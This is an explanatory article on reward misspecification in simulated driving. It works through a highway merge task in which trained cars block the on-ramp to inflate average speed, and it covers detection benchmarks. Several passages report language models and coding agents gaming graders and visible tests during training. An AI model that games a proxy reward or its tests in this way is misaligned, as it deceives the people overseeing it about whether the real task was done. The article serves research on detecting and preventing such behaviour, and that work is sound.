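# Reward misspecification in simulated autonomous driving

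## What does a driving simulator reward, and how can that reward be wrong?

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the score a machine learns to maximise and the result its designers want. In autonomous driving, it arises when researchers use reinforcement learning to train a driving program, called the agent. The agent learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and after each action it receives a number, the reward, that rates what happened. Any formula for good driving is an approximation, and agents sometimes find unsafe or useless behaviour that scores well on it, as when simulated cars raise the average speed on a highway by blocking an on-ramp.

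### One simulated car

*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026), from the University of Tartu in Estonia, describes one such system, in which cars were trained on a digital map of Tartu with 436 km of drivable lanes. Ten times a second, the agent in each car receives a description of its situation, called the state. It covers the car's own speed and size, the positions and speeds of the nearest 63 objects, the surrounding lanes and road edges, the colour of the traffic lights and the next two waypoints on the route. (Strictly speaking, this is an observation, because part of the state, such as tyre grip, is hidden from the agent.) The agent then picks an action, which combines one of 13 steering angles with one of 7 levels of acceleration or braking. The policy is the rule that leads from states to actions. Here it is a neural network with about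 600,000 adjustable numbers, and it gives a probability for each possible action.

The simulator computes the reward after each action. Reaching a waypoint adds 0.25. Hitting another vehicle subtracts $C(1 + 0.1v)$, where $v$ is the car's speed in metres per second and $C$ is a weight between 0 and 1. At full weight, a crash at 10 m/s (36 km/h) subtracts 2 points, as much as eight waypoints add. Crossing the stop line at a red light subtracts at most 1. Accelerating, braking or cornering harder than 3 m/s² subtracts up to 0.01 every tenth of a second. The car also receives small rewards for staying near the lane centre, pointing along the road and keeping moving. The researchers drew most of the weights at random for each car and gave them to the policy as inputs, so the training traffic mixes cautious cars with cars that receive almost no penalty for crashing. For testing, they set the weights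 to their maximum.

The agent's task is to collect as much reward as possible over time, which may mean giving up some now for more later. The quantity it maximises is the discounted return. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use a version that can be spelled out term by term. If a drive brings the rewards $r_0, r_1, r_2$ and so on, one for each step, the return of the policy $\pi$ is

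$$J(\pi) = (1-\gamma) \times \text{the average of } \left(r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right)$$

where the average runs over the many ways a drive under that policy can turn out. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, shrinks later rewards. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten decisions a second, a waypoint ten seconds away counts for about 37% of a waypoint reached now. The factor in front only rescales the sum into a weighted average per step. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, regard the discount as an aid to the learning algorithm; when they judge a reward for drives with a definite end, they add up the rewards undiscounted.

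### How the policy learns

The Tartu cars learned by Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common choice in driving research. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khan Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes how PPO works. The policy drives for a while, and a second network, the critic, estimates the return to expect from each situation. PPO then makes an action more probable in similar situations if it turned out better than the critic's estimate, and less probable if it turned out worse. The updated policy drives again, and the process repeats with the new data.

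PPO's distinguishing feature is a limit on each update. Suppose the old policy chose some successful action 10% of the time. With a typical limit of 20%, the algorithm gives no further credit for raising that probability beyond 12% in one round. But the limit is relative only to the previous version of the policy, so the policy can still drift very far from where it began over many rounds.

Behavioural cloning uses no reward. Researchers record an expert's driving as pairs of observation and action, and train the network to predict the action from the observation. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control*, describe this training as fast and simple but point to a weakness. During training, the network's predictions don't affect what it sees next, but when it drives, a small steering error puts the car somewhere the expert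 never was, and the next prediction is likely to be worse.

### From "drive well" to a formula

Learning by trial and error on public roads would cause real crashes and take far too long. In simulation, the two models that Sisask and colleagues trained drove the equivalent of 57 and 630 years, each in 8 to 10 days on a single graphics processor. Fast simulators gain speed by leaving out detail. They omit images and represent traffic as boxes moving among lines, whereas a photorealistic simulator such as CARLA runs comparatively slowly.

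Designers must also express the simulator's goal as a number. Knox and colleagues list what a full measure of good driving would include: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience, and effects on everyone outside the car. Someone has to measure each of these and combine them, but passengers, pedestrians and regulators would weigh them differently, as would people in different regions. In practice, designers settle for what the simulator can easily measure. Across about 100 studies that used CARLA, Delavari and colleagues found that the most common reward terms were penalties for collisions, terms for keeping to a target speed, and penalties for straying from the lane centre. Terms for comfort (jerky steering, hard braking) and traffic violations were less common. The same studies used 95 different evaluation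 metrics, so there was also little agreement on how to judge the result.

Some reward terms exist only to make learning possible. An agent that starts by steering at random will almost never reach its destination, so a reward given only on arrival teaches it very little. Designers therefore add rewards at every step, such as the lane-centre reward in Tartu. These speed up learning, but a car that rightly moves over to give a cyclist room loses lane-centre reward. The rules for ending a drive also affect the total reward. In Tartu, a crash ends the car's run if its collision weight is at least 0.5, so the car also loses any reward it might have earned afterwards. The collision formula does not include this loss.

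### Proxy reward, true reward and reward hacking

The true reward measures what the designers want, and the proxy reward is the one the agent trains on. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines misspecification as a proxy that fails to rank outcomes in the same order as the true reward. By this definition, the size of the numbers doesn't matter. Doubling every term in the Tartu formula would not change the ranking, but doubling only the reward for waypoints might make a risky overtaking manoeuvre worthwhile.

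Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort such errors by cause. Their example is a traffic authority that wants short commutes and, to reduce emissions, little acceleration. Its proxy reward may include both but give acceleration too little weight (misweighting). It may use a different quantity for the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time (an ontological error). Or it may measure too small an area. A city that monitors speeds only on its highways can improve its figures by pushing congestion onto local streets.

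Reward hacking is behaviour that scores well on the proxy but badly on the true reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) and Laidlaw and colleagues both describe it in nearly these words. "Badly" needs a standard of comparison, and Laidlaw and colleagues' formal definition uses a reference policy of acceptable behaviour. Knox and colleagues object to the name because it blames an agent that has correctly optimised a flawed formula. The objection is fair, and the term as used here implies no intent to cheat.

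A misspecified reward does not always lead to reward hacking. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxy rewards for tasks in traffic, epidemic control, blood-sugar management and an Atari game, and the true reward fell with five of them. A traffic reward that penalised acceleration too lightly was one of the four that did not cause a fall.

### Other reasons why a simulated car drives badly

A crash in a simulator is weak evidence of reward hacking, because several other faults produce crashes as well.

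A policy can drive badly for reasons other than a bad reward, most commonly too little training. An undertrained policy also scores badly on its own proxy reward, so more training should improve both its score and its driving. The Tartu cars still collided too often for real roads, and Sisask and colleagues propose longer training and larger networks as one remedy. Their networks were about a tenth the size of the one in Gigaflow, an earlier and much more successful system, although larger networks had made little difference in preliminary trials. Researchers can check the proxy score to tell weak learning from a bad reward, but they often don't report it. Knox and colleagues examined eight driving studies whose rewards included hints about how to drive, and only three reported the return, which is the total proxy reward. In the other five, a reader cannot easily tell whether frequent collisions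 came from the learning or from the reward.

Unrealistic driving can also come from a fault in the simulator's physics rather than in the reward. In early experiments, the Tartu cars took sharp bends at speeds that no real car could hold, because the simulated tyres had unlimited grip. The reward was sound, since getting round a bend quickly without crashing is good driving. Sisask and colleagues left the reward unchanged and added friction, so that a car entering a bend too fast now runs wide.

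Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), however, count the exploitation of simulator bugs as a second kind of reward hacking in *AI Finds A Way*. They call the boundary between the two kinds fuzzy, because the reward and the rules of the environment together define the task. For example, one of Pan and colleagues' agents played an Atari flying game with a reward for staying alive while shooting as little as possible, and it found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the game ran on. The distinction is still useful in practice, because fixing a faulty reward requires a new formula, while fixing faulty physics requires a better simulator.

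A reward can also rate several behaviours as equally good. The Tartu reward has no term for who should give way at a junction. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line, timed so that the two would collide if neither changed speed. None collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases and the car on the side road in only 41%. Hiding the stop lines from the agents changed the outcome of only one encounter. The cars had learned to avoid each other, which the reward encouraged, and had settled who went first by some convention of their own. This is misspecification because the traffic code requires the car on the side road to give way, while the reward is the same whichever car does. It is hardly reward hacking, since the car on the side road gains no extra reward for breaking the rule.

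### Training on one reward, scoring on another

Nobody can write down the full true reward for driving, so most of the experimental evidence on reward hacking comes from tasks simple enough for researchers to write down a stand-in for the true reward. Pan and colleagues pair each proxy with such a stand-in, train the agent on the proxy alone, and then score the finished policy on the stand-in. In their traffic task, the agent might train on average speed while the experimenters track commute times. If average speed improves while commute times get worse, undertraining cannot be the explanation.

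The method lets experimenters fully control the error and measure the damage it causes. But the "true" reward is itself a short formula, chosen by the same people who chose the proxy, so the results show how agents respond to a known mistake but give little evidence of how often designers make one. The same simulator also computes both rewards, so a physics bug can inflate both.

Studies of city driving often use a looser version, with a benchmark's official score in place of the true reward. These scores need checking by eye. Sisask and colleagues reviewed 110 red-light violations that CARLA had recorded for one of their policies and attributed about 84% to a difference in rules. In those cases, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light changed, which CARLA counts as a violation but their training simulator does not. They attributed the remaining 16% to reward hacking.

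### The simulators

The simulators in this research differ most in how much of the world they model and how they control the other cars. Many use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula that makes each simulated driver go as fast as possible but slow down when too close to the car in front. Others replay recorded traffic or use self-play, in which the other road users are copies of the agent.

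| Simulator | What it simulates | Who controls the other road users | What it is used to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow on SUMO | Highway traffic, car by car, without camera images | The IDM | Whether a few trained cars help or harm traffic flow |
| CARLA | Photorealistic towns with weather, vehicle physics and sensors | Built-in traffic software | City routes: completion, collisions, traffic violations |
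| nuPlan | City scenes rebuilt from recorded human driving | Recorded motion or the IDM | Planning in which each decision affects what comes next |
| NAVSIM | Short recorded scenes with real sensor data | Recorded motion, in the original version | Planned paths a few seconds long |
| Waymax | Recorded scenes reduced to objects and lanes | The IDM, in the Tartu tests | Collisions, leaving the road, progress |
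| PufferDrive | Objects and lanes, at very high speed | Copies of the agent | Large-scale self-play training |

The choice in the third column affects what a collision means. A replayed car cannot brake for an agent that pulls out in front of it, whereas a copy of the agent may yield unusually readily. Sisask and colleagues suspect that their policies came to rely too heavily on other vehicles cooperating, which would have hurt the policies' performance in CARLA and Waymax.

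Several of these programs are still changing. CARLA has two recent releases on different graphics engines. Version 0.10.0, from December 2024, runs on Unreal Engine 5.5, while version 0.9.16, from September 2025, upgrades the older Unreal Engine 4.26 version (MattRoweEAIF, 2025, *CARLA 0.9.16 Release*). SUMO, the traffic simulator that *Flow* connects to a reinforcement-learning library, reached version 1.27.1 in June 2026 (Banse, 2026, *Eclipse SUMO 1.27.1 Is Now Available!*), and Eclipse SUMO's *SUMO Developer Meetings 2026* (2026) records plans in October for one more release that year. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, checked Flow's code in May 2025 and found no change since July 2024. *CounterPlay* (2026), a paper on self-play driving, cites PufferDrive version 2.0.0, from 2025.

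## What happens when a highway merge task rewards average speed?

On a simulated highway with one on-ramp, cars trained to raise the average speed of traffic learn to stop on the ramp and stay there. Pan and colleagues built this merge task in Flow, and at least three other groups have since used it to test remedies for reward hacking. The task's rewards are short formulas, so a few lines of arithmetic are enough to explain why the cars stop.

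### The road and the cars

The road is a straight highway that cars join from a ramp. Flow's documentation lists three standard versions of this merge. Most of the cars follow the IDM and stand in for human drivers. A single trained policy controls the rest, a small fleet that must merge from the ramp.

At each time step, the policy receives the position and speed of every car in its fleet and of the cars directly in front of and behind each one. It gets no information about traffic further away, so its inputs never include the average speed of the whole road, which largely determines its reward. The policy then sets an acceleration for each of its cars.

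*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) describes the task as having 50 input numbers, 10 output numbers and 300 time steps per drive. Ten outputs allow for ten trained cars at once, with five inputs each, one fewer than Pan and colleagues' description implies. Five inputs would be enough for a car's own speed plus the speed of each neighbour and the gap to it. The outputs lie between 0 and 1, but the cars learn to stop, so the simulator presumably converts the outputs to a range that includes braking.

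Laidlaw and colleagues train the policy with PPO for 250 rounds of 40,000 steps, or ten million steps in total, which is about 33,000 full drives. Their discount factor is 0.99 per step, so a reward at the end of a 300-step drive counts about 5% as much as the same reward at the start.

### The simulated drivers

Martin Treiber, Ansgar Hennecke and Dirk Helbing published the IDM in 2000. It computes a driver's acceleration from the car's speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the car in front, and the closing speed $\Delta v$, which is the driver's own speed minus that of the car in front:

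$$\text{acceleration} = a\left[1-\left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^4-\left(\frac{s^*}{s}\right)^2\right]$$

$$s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The 1 in the bracket stands for full acceleration, $a$, which a driver uses when starting from rest on an empty road. The next term, usually given an exponent of 4, grows with speed and cancels the 1 when the car reaches the driver's desired speed, $v_0$. The last term slows the car by comparing the gap the driver wants, $s^*$, with the actual gap. Because this term is squared, braking becomes very strong when the actual gap is much too short.

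The desired gap has three parts. A driver keeps a minimum distance $s_0$ even at a standstill, adds the distance the car covers in $T$ seconds, and adds more when closing in on a slower car. In the last part, $b$ is the braking rate the driver finds comfortable.

Suppose that drivers want to go 30 m/s, with $T$ = 1 second, $s_0$ = 2 m, $a$ = 1 m/s² and $b$ = 1.5 m/s². Under the formula, a driver going 20 m/s on an empty road speeds up at 0.8 m/s², while a driver following another car at 20 m/s holds that speed with a gap of about 25 m. If a car from the ramp pulls in 30 m ahead of the second driver at only 15 m/s, that driver brakes at 3.6 m/s², which is harder than the 3 m/s² at which the Tartu cars start to lose reward. The next driver back then brakes too, so one merging car can slow a string of cars behind it.

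Under the same formula, a car at rest 2 m behind a stopped car stays there until the car in front moves, because the desired gap equals the actual gap and the bracket comes to 1 − 0 − 1 = 0. The equation doesn't account for waiting time or let a car steer around the one in front, so a single stopped car can block the ramp for everyone behind it.

### Two rewards that differ in one term

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, list what goes into each reward. The proxy combines speed, acceleration and headway (the distance to the car in front) with weights of 1, 1 and 0.1. The true reward has the same weights but puts commute time in place of speed. With signs added, the two formulas are:

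$$R_{\text{proxy}} = \text{average speed} - \text{acceleration} - 0.1 \times \text{close following}$$

$$R_{\text{true}} = -\,\text{average commute time} - \text{acceleration} - 0.1 \times \text{close following}$$

Liu and colleagues give the weights without signs or units. Commute time and acceleration have minus signs here because Pan and colleagues state that the objective is to minimise both. The sign of the headway term is inferred from ordinary traffic practice, where following too closely is the fault. Laidlaw and colleagues describe the same task more briefly, as average speed against average commute time. Liu and colleagues adopted their set-up, so the shorter description probably just omits the two minor terms.

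The weights are hard to interpret without the scale of each term. Laidlaw and colleagues report that the proxy reward has a standard deviation of 0.0002 when the cars drive like humans. Speeds in metres per second would vary far more than that, so the program must scale them down before adding the terms. Equal weights of 1 therefore do not mean that an extra 1 m/s of speed offsets an extra 1 m/s² of acceleration.

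Average speed is a natural reward for a traffic engineer to choose. A simulator can measure it at any moment, whereas commute time is known only when the car arrives. Average speed also seems to track the real goal. Laidlaw and colleagues plotted the two rewards for cars that imitate IDM drivers and found that higher average speeds went with shorter commutes. Human drivers rarely park on a ramp, so low average speed in ordinary traffic is a sign of congestion, which delays everyone.

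Pan and colleagues' own measurements are less favourable to the proxy. They compared the two rewards over 30 drives by a given policy, both early in training and at its best proxy score. When speed replaced commute time in the merge task, the two rewards were negatively correlated, which happened with none of the other faulty rewards they examined. This is compatible with the earlier finding, which concerns human-like driving rather than policies in training. Speed is therefore a good proxy only for a particular way of driving, and training changes how the cars drive.

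### Why a blocked ramp scores well

When a trained car merges, the highway drivers behind it brake and the average speed drops. When it waits on the ramp instead, they don't have to brake and can drive faster. The stopped car and any cars stuck behind it lower the average, but the highway cars greatly outnumber them. The average rises if the total gain in speed on the highway exceeds the total loss on the ramp.

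An invented example with round numbers makes the trade clear. Suppose that 22 cars all travel at 20 m/s, so the average is 20 m/s. Two of them then stop on the ramp, and the other 20 speed up to 25 m/s. The new average is

$$\frac{20 \times 25 + 2 \times 0}{22} \approx 22.7 \text{ m/s}$$

The proxy reward has improved by more than a tenth. Now suppose that each car has 600 m to cover. At 20 m/s, everyone takes 30 seconds. After the change, 20 cars take 24 seconds, and two never arrive. If the drive ends after 300 seconds and each stopped car counts as having taken all of that time, the average commute is

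$$\frac{20 \times 24 + 2 \times 300}{22} \approx 49 \text{ seconds}$$

Average speed and average commute time diverge because a car's speed can't fall below zero. A car that stops lowers the total speed by at most its own 20 m/s, however long it waits, while its commute time keeps growing. Average speed at any given moment is therefore the same whether a stopped car has been waiting for a minute or an hour.

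By the same arithmetic, blocking raises average speed only if the moving cars speed up enough to offset the stopped ones. With two of 22 cars stopped, the other 20 need to exceed 22 m/s, a gain of only 10%. If half of the cars came from the ramp, the other half would have to double their speed. Light traffic would also remove the incentive, since a merging car would not slow anyone down. The proxy could therefore pass a test on a quiet road and fail at rush hour.

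Even the true reward, average commute time, depends on how long the drive lasts. In the example, a drive that ended after 90 seconds would give an average commute of exactly 30 seconds, the same as before the block. A shorter drive would make the block look like an improvement. Counting only completed trips would do the same, because it would leave out the cars still waiting, and the 20 cars that arrive take 24 seconds each.

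The smaller terms in the proxy do not discourage the block. A parked car does not accelerate, and highway drivers who never have to brake for a merging car drive more smoothly. Both effects improve the acceleration term, which the designers included to encourage gentle driving.

The policy can learn to block the ramp without working this out in advance, because a car only has to brake there by chance during training and score better for it. Pan and colleagues saw cars block the ramp completely only with larger networks; with smaller ones, the cars merged and slowed the highway slightly.

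The damage is much worse in the simulator than in the example. Laidlaw and colleagues trained policies on the proxy without any constraints, and the median true reward over five runs was about −57,400. Cars that imitated IDM drivers scored about −2,280. One reason is probably that cars reaching the ramp after the block has formed also have to wait, and the example leaves out this queue.

### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

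Pan and colleagues tested four faulty traffic rewards, each differing from the true objective in one respect. One of them replaces commute time with speed.

| Fault in the proxy reward | Type of error | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Too small a penalty for acceleration | Wrong weight | No |
| Too small a penalty for changing lanes | Wrong weight | Yes |
| Average speed in place of commute time | Wrong concept | Yes |
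| Speed measured only near the merge | Wrong scope | Yes |

Some of these tests used a different road, a bottleneck where four lanes narrow to two and then to one. Between 10 and 20 IDM cars share it with one to four trained cars. Pan and colleagues tried a weighting error on each road. They presumably tested the lane-change case on the bottleneck, where cars have to change lanes to get through.

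The two weighting errors had different results, so the type of error alone does not predict harm. Making the acceleration penalty too light leaves the commute term intact, so a car that blocked the ramp would still lose a lot of reward. The agent can gain a little by driving more jerkily, but no new strategy becomes worthwhile. Making the lane-change penalty too light did lower the true reward. Pan and colleagues do not describe the resulting driving, but cars that switch lanes freely ahead of a bottleneck could easily force others to brake.

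The "no" for acceleration means only that the true reward did not fall as the networks grew. Some of the policies may still have driven badly. For a separate experiment, one of the researchers graded finished policies by comparing their true rewards, and labelled 7 of the 10 from the merge road's weighting error as problematic. The grades were relative, so they don't contradict the table, but they are a reason not to treat it as evidence that the policies drove well.

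A proxy reward that measures the wrong concept is harder to fix than one that gives the right concept the wrong weight. If the proxy gives commute time too little weight, a designer can raise that weight until the cars merge again, but no choice of weights will make a proxy that contains only speed account for commute time. In the example above, giving speed more weight would only make blocking more attractive.

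The scope error also concerns speed. If the two stopped cars in the example stood outside the monitored stretch near the merge, the recorded average would be 25 m/s instead of 22.7 m/s, because it would exclude the cars whose stopping lets the others go faster. An even smaller gain on the highway would then make stopping worthwhile for the agent.

### Other rewards for a merge

The code of the *MITC Project*, which accompanies a paper on reducing congestion with trained cars, has separate merge experiments for rewarding average speed and for rewarding outflow, the rate at which cars leave the road. Outflow has an advantage over average speed because a car that never leaves adds nothing to it. It could still be exploited in the same way in heavy traffic, since closing the ramp does not reduce outflow if the highway alone can supply enough cars to fill the exit.

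The Farama Foundation, which maintains open-source software for reinforcement learning, offers a merge task whose reward includes a term for cars on the merging lane. The agent is a single car that drives past the ramp, and its task, according to the foundation's documentation, is to keep up a high speed while making room for others to join. For each controlled car on the merging lane, the program calculates how far its speed falls below its target, as a fraction of that target, so a car at its target speed adds 0 and a stationary one adds 1. The code labels this term an altruistic penalty.

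A similar term in Flow's proxy would penalize every stopped car, but the penalty would have to be large enough. In the example, blocking the ramp raises the average speed by 2.7 m/s, so a penalty of 1 m/s for each of the two stopped cars would not cancel the gain. The designer would also need to have anticipated the blocked ramp, and the original proxy failed because nobody had.

### Strengths and gaps of the test

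The merge task suits research on reward hacking because the two rewards differ in a single term, so that term is the likely cause when the proxy score rises and the true score collapses. The resulting behaviour is also easy to recognise in a picture of the road, which is rarely true of a failure in a large neural network. The task also needs little computing power. Liu and colleagues' training runs took between 5 and 10 hours on one graphics card.

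Several groups have reproduced the blocked ramp, but their results are not independent. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues built largely on Laidlaw and colleagues' code, and Liu and colleagues started from the same group's trained policies. Laidlaw and colleagues also chose their training settings partly to ensure that reward hacking would occur when nothing restrained it. This makes their setup suitable for testing remedies, but not for estimating how common reward hacking is.

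The block is easier to sustain in simulation than on a real road because the IDM drivers on the ramp wait without limit. Real drivers would sound their horns, squeeze past on the shoulder or call the police. The simulated road also has no pedestrians, cyclists, junctions or traffic lights, and the policy receives exact positions and speeds, which a real car would have to estimate from its sensors.

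The goal is unusual for a self-driving car. The policy controls a fleet for the benefit of all traffic, and its reward includes the speeds of cars outside the fleet. A private car rewarded for reaching its own destination would gain nothing by parking on a ramp. The example therefore applies most directly to traffic management, where an operator might well accept a delay for a few drivers in exchange for smoother flow. Ramp meters, the traffic lights at the entrances to busy highways, already delay drivers for this reason, but they eventually let the cars through.

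Flow's developers knew that a good average can hide an unfair result. *Benchmarks for Reinforcement Learning in Mixed Autonomy Traffic*, a set of slides on Flow's test tasks, lists passenger comfort and fairness as future work, including whether reinforcement learning can find the best outcome for everyone "without unfair penalties". Average commute time partly accounts for fairness, because one very long wait raises it. But a policy could still hold two cars for a minute each to save the other 20 a little over six seconds apiece, and the true reward would improve.

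The harm in this task is delay. A car stopped on the ramp is in little danger because every simulated driver behind it brakes in time. On a real highway, a stationary car in an unexpected place can cause a serious crash. Neither reward has a term for collisions, so a crash would affect either one only through changes in speed, delay and braking.

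## Do more capable driving agents exploit a faulty reward more?

The cars in the merge task block the ramp completely only when a fairly large neural network controls them. From this and similar results, Pan and colleagues inferred that more capable agents often exploit a faulty reward more, earning a higher proxy reward but a lower true reward than less capable ones. If this is right, a reward that works for today's driving agents may fail for more capable ones. The 2022 experiments are still the main evidence for the claim in driving. Later studies, nearly all on language models, have had mixed results.

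### Larger networks and finer control

Pan and colleagues define an agent's optimisation power as the range of policies it can effectively search. They varied it by changing network size, training length, the precision of the agent's actions and the quality of its observations. The traffic experiments cover network size and action precision.

The experiments varied network size by changing the width and depth of the policy network and the critic together, while keeping the task and the proxy reward fixed. Depending on the task, the largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters as the smallest. On the merge task, when the proxy used average speed in place of commute time, larger networks scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true reward, as they did with the other four proxies that caused harm. In the Atari flying game, by contrast, larger networks earned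 a higher true reward, which was the game score, because they flew more skilfully and survived longer, collecting more points on the way.

The researchers varied precision by rounding each acceleration to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With a step of 0.5, an output of 0.3 becomes 0.5. As the steps got smaller, the proxy reward stayed roughly constant while the true reward fell. This supports the claim less strongly than the size result does, because an agent that exploits a fault more should gain proxy reward. Finer control seems to have led the agent to drive differently, in a way that scored about as well on the proxy but served commuters worse.

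The other two measures gave similar results outside traffic. On an Atari task, longer training at first raised both the proxy and true rewards, then lowered the true reward. In the epidemic task, more testing of the population gave the agent better information, but it reached a similar proxy reward and a slightly lower true reward.

### The switch from merging to blocking

Pan and colleagues use the physics term "phase transition" for a threshold of capability at which an agent's behaviour changes qualitatively and the true reward drops sharply. They found four such transitions among the nine faulty rewards. In the merge task, the threshold separates policies that merge from policies that block the ramp. A designer who tested only small networks would see a small drop in true reward and might expect only a slightly larger drop from a slightly larger network.

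Some of the abruptness comes from the task itself, because a permanent block lengthens commutes so much that few outcomes fall between a merge and a disaster. In *Preventing Reward Hacking with Occupancy Measure Regularization*, an earlier version of their work on correlated proxies, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained networks of one size on the merge task with three kinds of penalty for departing from human-like driving, each at 14 strengths. All 42 median true rewards were either between about −1,250 and −2,300 or below −45,000. With one kind of penalty, a single doubling of its strength moved the median from about −53,400 to −1,250. Network size was fixed, so these results show that changing other settings can also cause a sudden switch between merging and blocking.

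### Few runs and small networks

Chance affects every training run through the network's starting values, the actions the agent tries and the traffic it meets. Researchers therefore repeat a run with several random seeds, the numbers that determine the computer's random choices. Pan and colleagues do not report how many seeds they used at each network size. Their detection benchmark contains 23 policies from this version of the merge task, so the observed threshold is probably based on a few dozen runs at most.

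Using a single run per network size would be risky near a threshold, because the random seed could shift where the threshold appears. At one penalty strength, Laidlaw and colleagues had five runs that differed only in their seeds. The median true reward was about −1,340, with a standard deviation of about 22,600. Four runs near the median and one at about −58,000, roughly the score of a fully blocked ramp, would produce that spread. One of the five car fleets therefore seems to have learned to block the ramp while the rest learned to merge.

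Language models show the same sensitivity. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in *SimHack* in which models learned to solve coding problems and could cheat. They defined the onset of reward hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers involved cheating. For each of eight training set-ups, they made ten runs, used five to estimate the typical onset and compared the estimate with the other five. The estimate was off by about 24%, so even five runs give only a rough idea of when reward hacking begins.

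Laidlaw and colleagues used small networks for the merge task, with four layers of 512 units and about 800,000 parameters, slightly more than the Tartu policy has. They chose sizes at which agents hacked the reward consistently. This suggests that agents with smaller networks hacked it less reliably, which indirectly supports the size effect, but they published no comparison. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used the same network for traffic, so they did not retest the effect either.

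Network size is also a doubtful measure of capability. Pan and colleagues tried other measures because they acknowledge that larger networks do not always make more capable agents, and the preliminary trials in Tartu also suggest this. On the merge task, holding a car still on a ramp is a simple manoeuvre that a small network could surely represent. Larger networks may therefore be better at discovering the block during training, rather than at carrying it out. Training a small network to copy a large network's block would distinguish between these explanations.

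### Hacking despite a good correlation

One possible explanation for these results is that the proxies tracked the true reward poorly, and that a proxy which tracked it closely would be safe. Pan and colleagues tested this by measuring the Pearson correlation between the proxy and true rewards, which runs from −1, when one always falls in proportion as the other rises, to 1, when they rise together in proportion. They measured it on 30 drives by a policy from the first 1% of training and 30 by the version with the highest proxy score.

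In most cases, reward hacking happened even though the correlation was clearly positive. The correlation was lower for the trained policies than for the early ones but still high. With only 30 drives, the individual figures are imprecise. For example, a measured correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with a real one from about 0.2 to 0.7.

The correlation is measured across drives by a single policy, but training changes the policy. If every car merges in those drives, they include no example of a switch to blocking, so the correlation can be high even when the reward has a serious fault.

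The negative correlation on the merge task was the exception. One likely reason is that an untrained policy acts almost at random, so in some drives cars move slowly on the ramp and in effect briefly block it. The best-known case of reward hacking in traffic therefore involves an unusually bad proxy. The other cases are better evidence that hacking can occur even with a good one.

### Later tests of the claim

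No published study appears to have repeated the size comparison on the merge task or any other driving task. The closest controlled test uses language models. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters to answer medical questions, using a weaker model to mark answers against a list of criteria and a panel of other graders as the standard. All three models earned similar marks from the weak grader, and the larger ones did better with the panel. The share of newly earned marks that the panel rejected grew at a comparable rate in all three, so size neither prevented the exploitation nor made it worse.

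Comparisons between finished models, however, tend to show less exploitation by more capable ones. *SpecBench* (2026) measures how much worse a coding agent's program does on hidden tests than on the tests the agent can see. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though every model had one. In *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, more capable and newer models mostly hacked less, except for OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 on ambiguous problems. The models also differ in training, so neither benchmark isolates the effect of capability.

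*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) suggests why the results diverge. It studied language models that stopped cheating for a while during training and then started again. When given easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept solving them honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B, which found fewer correct solutions, went back to cheating. The researchers then limited how many correct answers could count towards each update. The tighter the limit, the sooner both models returned to cheating. On this account, the models cheated when honest solutions brought too little reward.

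The same reasoning fits driving. A skilled coding model can earn the full reward without cheating, because an honest program can pass every visible test. On a busy merge, however, blocking the ramp probably produces a higher average speed than any considerate way of driving, and a better optimiser will tend to find that strategy. More training power should help where good driving also earns a high score, and there is some evidence of this. *CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) found that driving agents improved with larger training batches when the reward consisted mainly of completing the route. The 2022 claim is best read as conditional. Capability makes hacking worse when the best way to score on the proxy is a bad way to drive, as in the merge task.

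### Polynomaly

Because a sudden switch is hard to predict from smaller agents, Pan and colleagues proposed inspecting each policy after training. They built a benchmark for this, Polynomaly, from traffic and epidemic policies of different sizes. A detector receives an unknown policy and a trusted one, which people have judged acceptable though not optimal. It must decide whether the unknown policy is acceptable or problematic without seeing the true reward.

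One researcher assigned the labels, based on 5 to 32 drives per policy, and left out ambiguous cases. This makes the task easier than it would be in practice, where borderline policies must be labeled too.

The basic detectors compare the two policies' action distributions at each step of a drive. One of the measures they use is the Hellinger distance. For policies $P$ and $Q$ that choose among separate actions $a$, it is

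$$H(P,Q) = \sqrt{1-\sum_a \sqrt{P(a)\,Q(a)}}$$

The distance is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they share no action. If the trusted policy brakes 10% of the time in some situation, the unknown policy brakes 40% of the time, and both otherwise keep their speed, the distance is about 0.26. Another detector uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each distribution lies from the average of the two. The detectors reduce the step-by-step distances to one score for the drive, either their mean or their range (the largest minus the smallest).

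Pan and colleagues rate a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen problematic policy a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Random guessing scores 50% and a perfect ranking scores 100%.

| Faulty reward | Policies | Mean Jensen–Shannon | Mean Hellinger | Range of Hellinger |
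|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge: speed in place of commute time | 23 | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck: lane changes penalised too lightly | 12 | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |

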